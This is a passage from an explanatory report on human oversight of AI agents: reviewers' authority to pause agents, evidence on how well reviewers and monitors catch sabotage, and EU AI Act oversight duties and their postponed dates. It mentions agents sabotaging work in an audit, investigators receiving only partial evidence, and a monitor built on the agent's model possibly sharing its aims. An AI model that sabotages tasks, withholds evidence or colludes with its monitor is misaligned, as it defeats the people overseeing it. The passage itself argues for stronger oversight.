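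The published times don't show whether the staff member lacked the authority to stop the run, lacked the means, or needed the time to work out what was happening. In any of these cases, being better at noticing sabotage would have saved at most a few minutes.

A reviewer needs the power to stop an agent if harm could grow while they look for a manager. Pausing is usually much less disruptive than shutting down, so a company could let any reviewer on duty pause an agent on reasonable suspicion, and require a second person to end or restart the work. An auditor looking at last month's sessions mainly needs complete records and the right to call for an investigation. The case for letting reviewers stop an agent rests partly on common sense, but the nurse who recognised a baby's seizures two nights before she could persuade a doctor shows how a lack of authority can delay the response to a real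 problem.

### Is human review worth it?

There are good reasons to think human review adds little. When paid testers and a classifier judged the same dangerous commands, the testers refused only 5% of those the classifier allowed. People who researched a language model's answers for 20 minutes were no more accurate than if they had accepted them all. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that the problem gets worse as AI improves, because reviewers lose the practice that made them competent. It argues that review without the necessary skill becomes a formality, and cites flight simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time even though they had the information to catch the automated system's mistake.

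Much of this evidence concerns people who were rushed or lacked the expertise for the task. The expert in Anthropic's blind audit identified two saboteurs that the automated reports had missed, although the sabotage was overt. METR's investigators designed a simple test and discovered from it that they had received only part of the evidence. Both the expert and the investigators chose what to examine and had hours or days to do it.

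The objection is largely right about routine approvals, and companies have good reason to automate most of them. It is much weaker against a small number of skilled reviewers with time and access to independent records. Human reviewers also guard against a failure that more software may not fix, since a monitor built on the same model as the agent could share its faults or even its aims. How much protection they add depends on whether they miss different things than the monitor does, and the test with dangerous commands suggests they may not.

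The World Economic Forum article recommends that the rules require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override a system and to practise regularly without it, as pilots do. A scored work sample could serve as that demonstration if the company repeated it every year or so.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the companies that provide high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Under Article 14, providers must design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop the system safely.

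Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. An organisation that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act sets no minimum hit rate and no method for testing competence, so an organisation could try to comply by giving its overseers a short course and a job title.

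The Act requires something close to a blind second check for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, explains that the new timetable covers the part of the Act that contains both articles. The law firm Cooley gives these dates:

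| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley also lists a later deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. A separate duty to make sure staff understand AI has applied since February 2025, but the amendment softened it.

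Many AI agents will fall outside these rules, because whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for. A company whose agent ranks job applicants will probably have to provide competent overseers from December 2027, but a company whose agent only edits an online shop's code probably won't, even if sabotage by that agent could do more damage.
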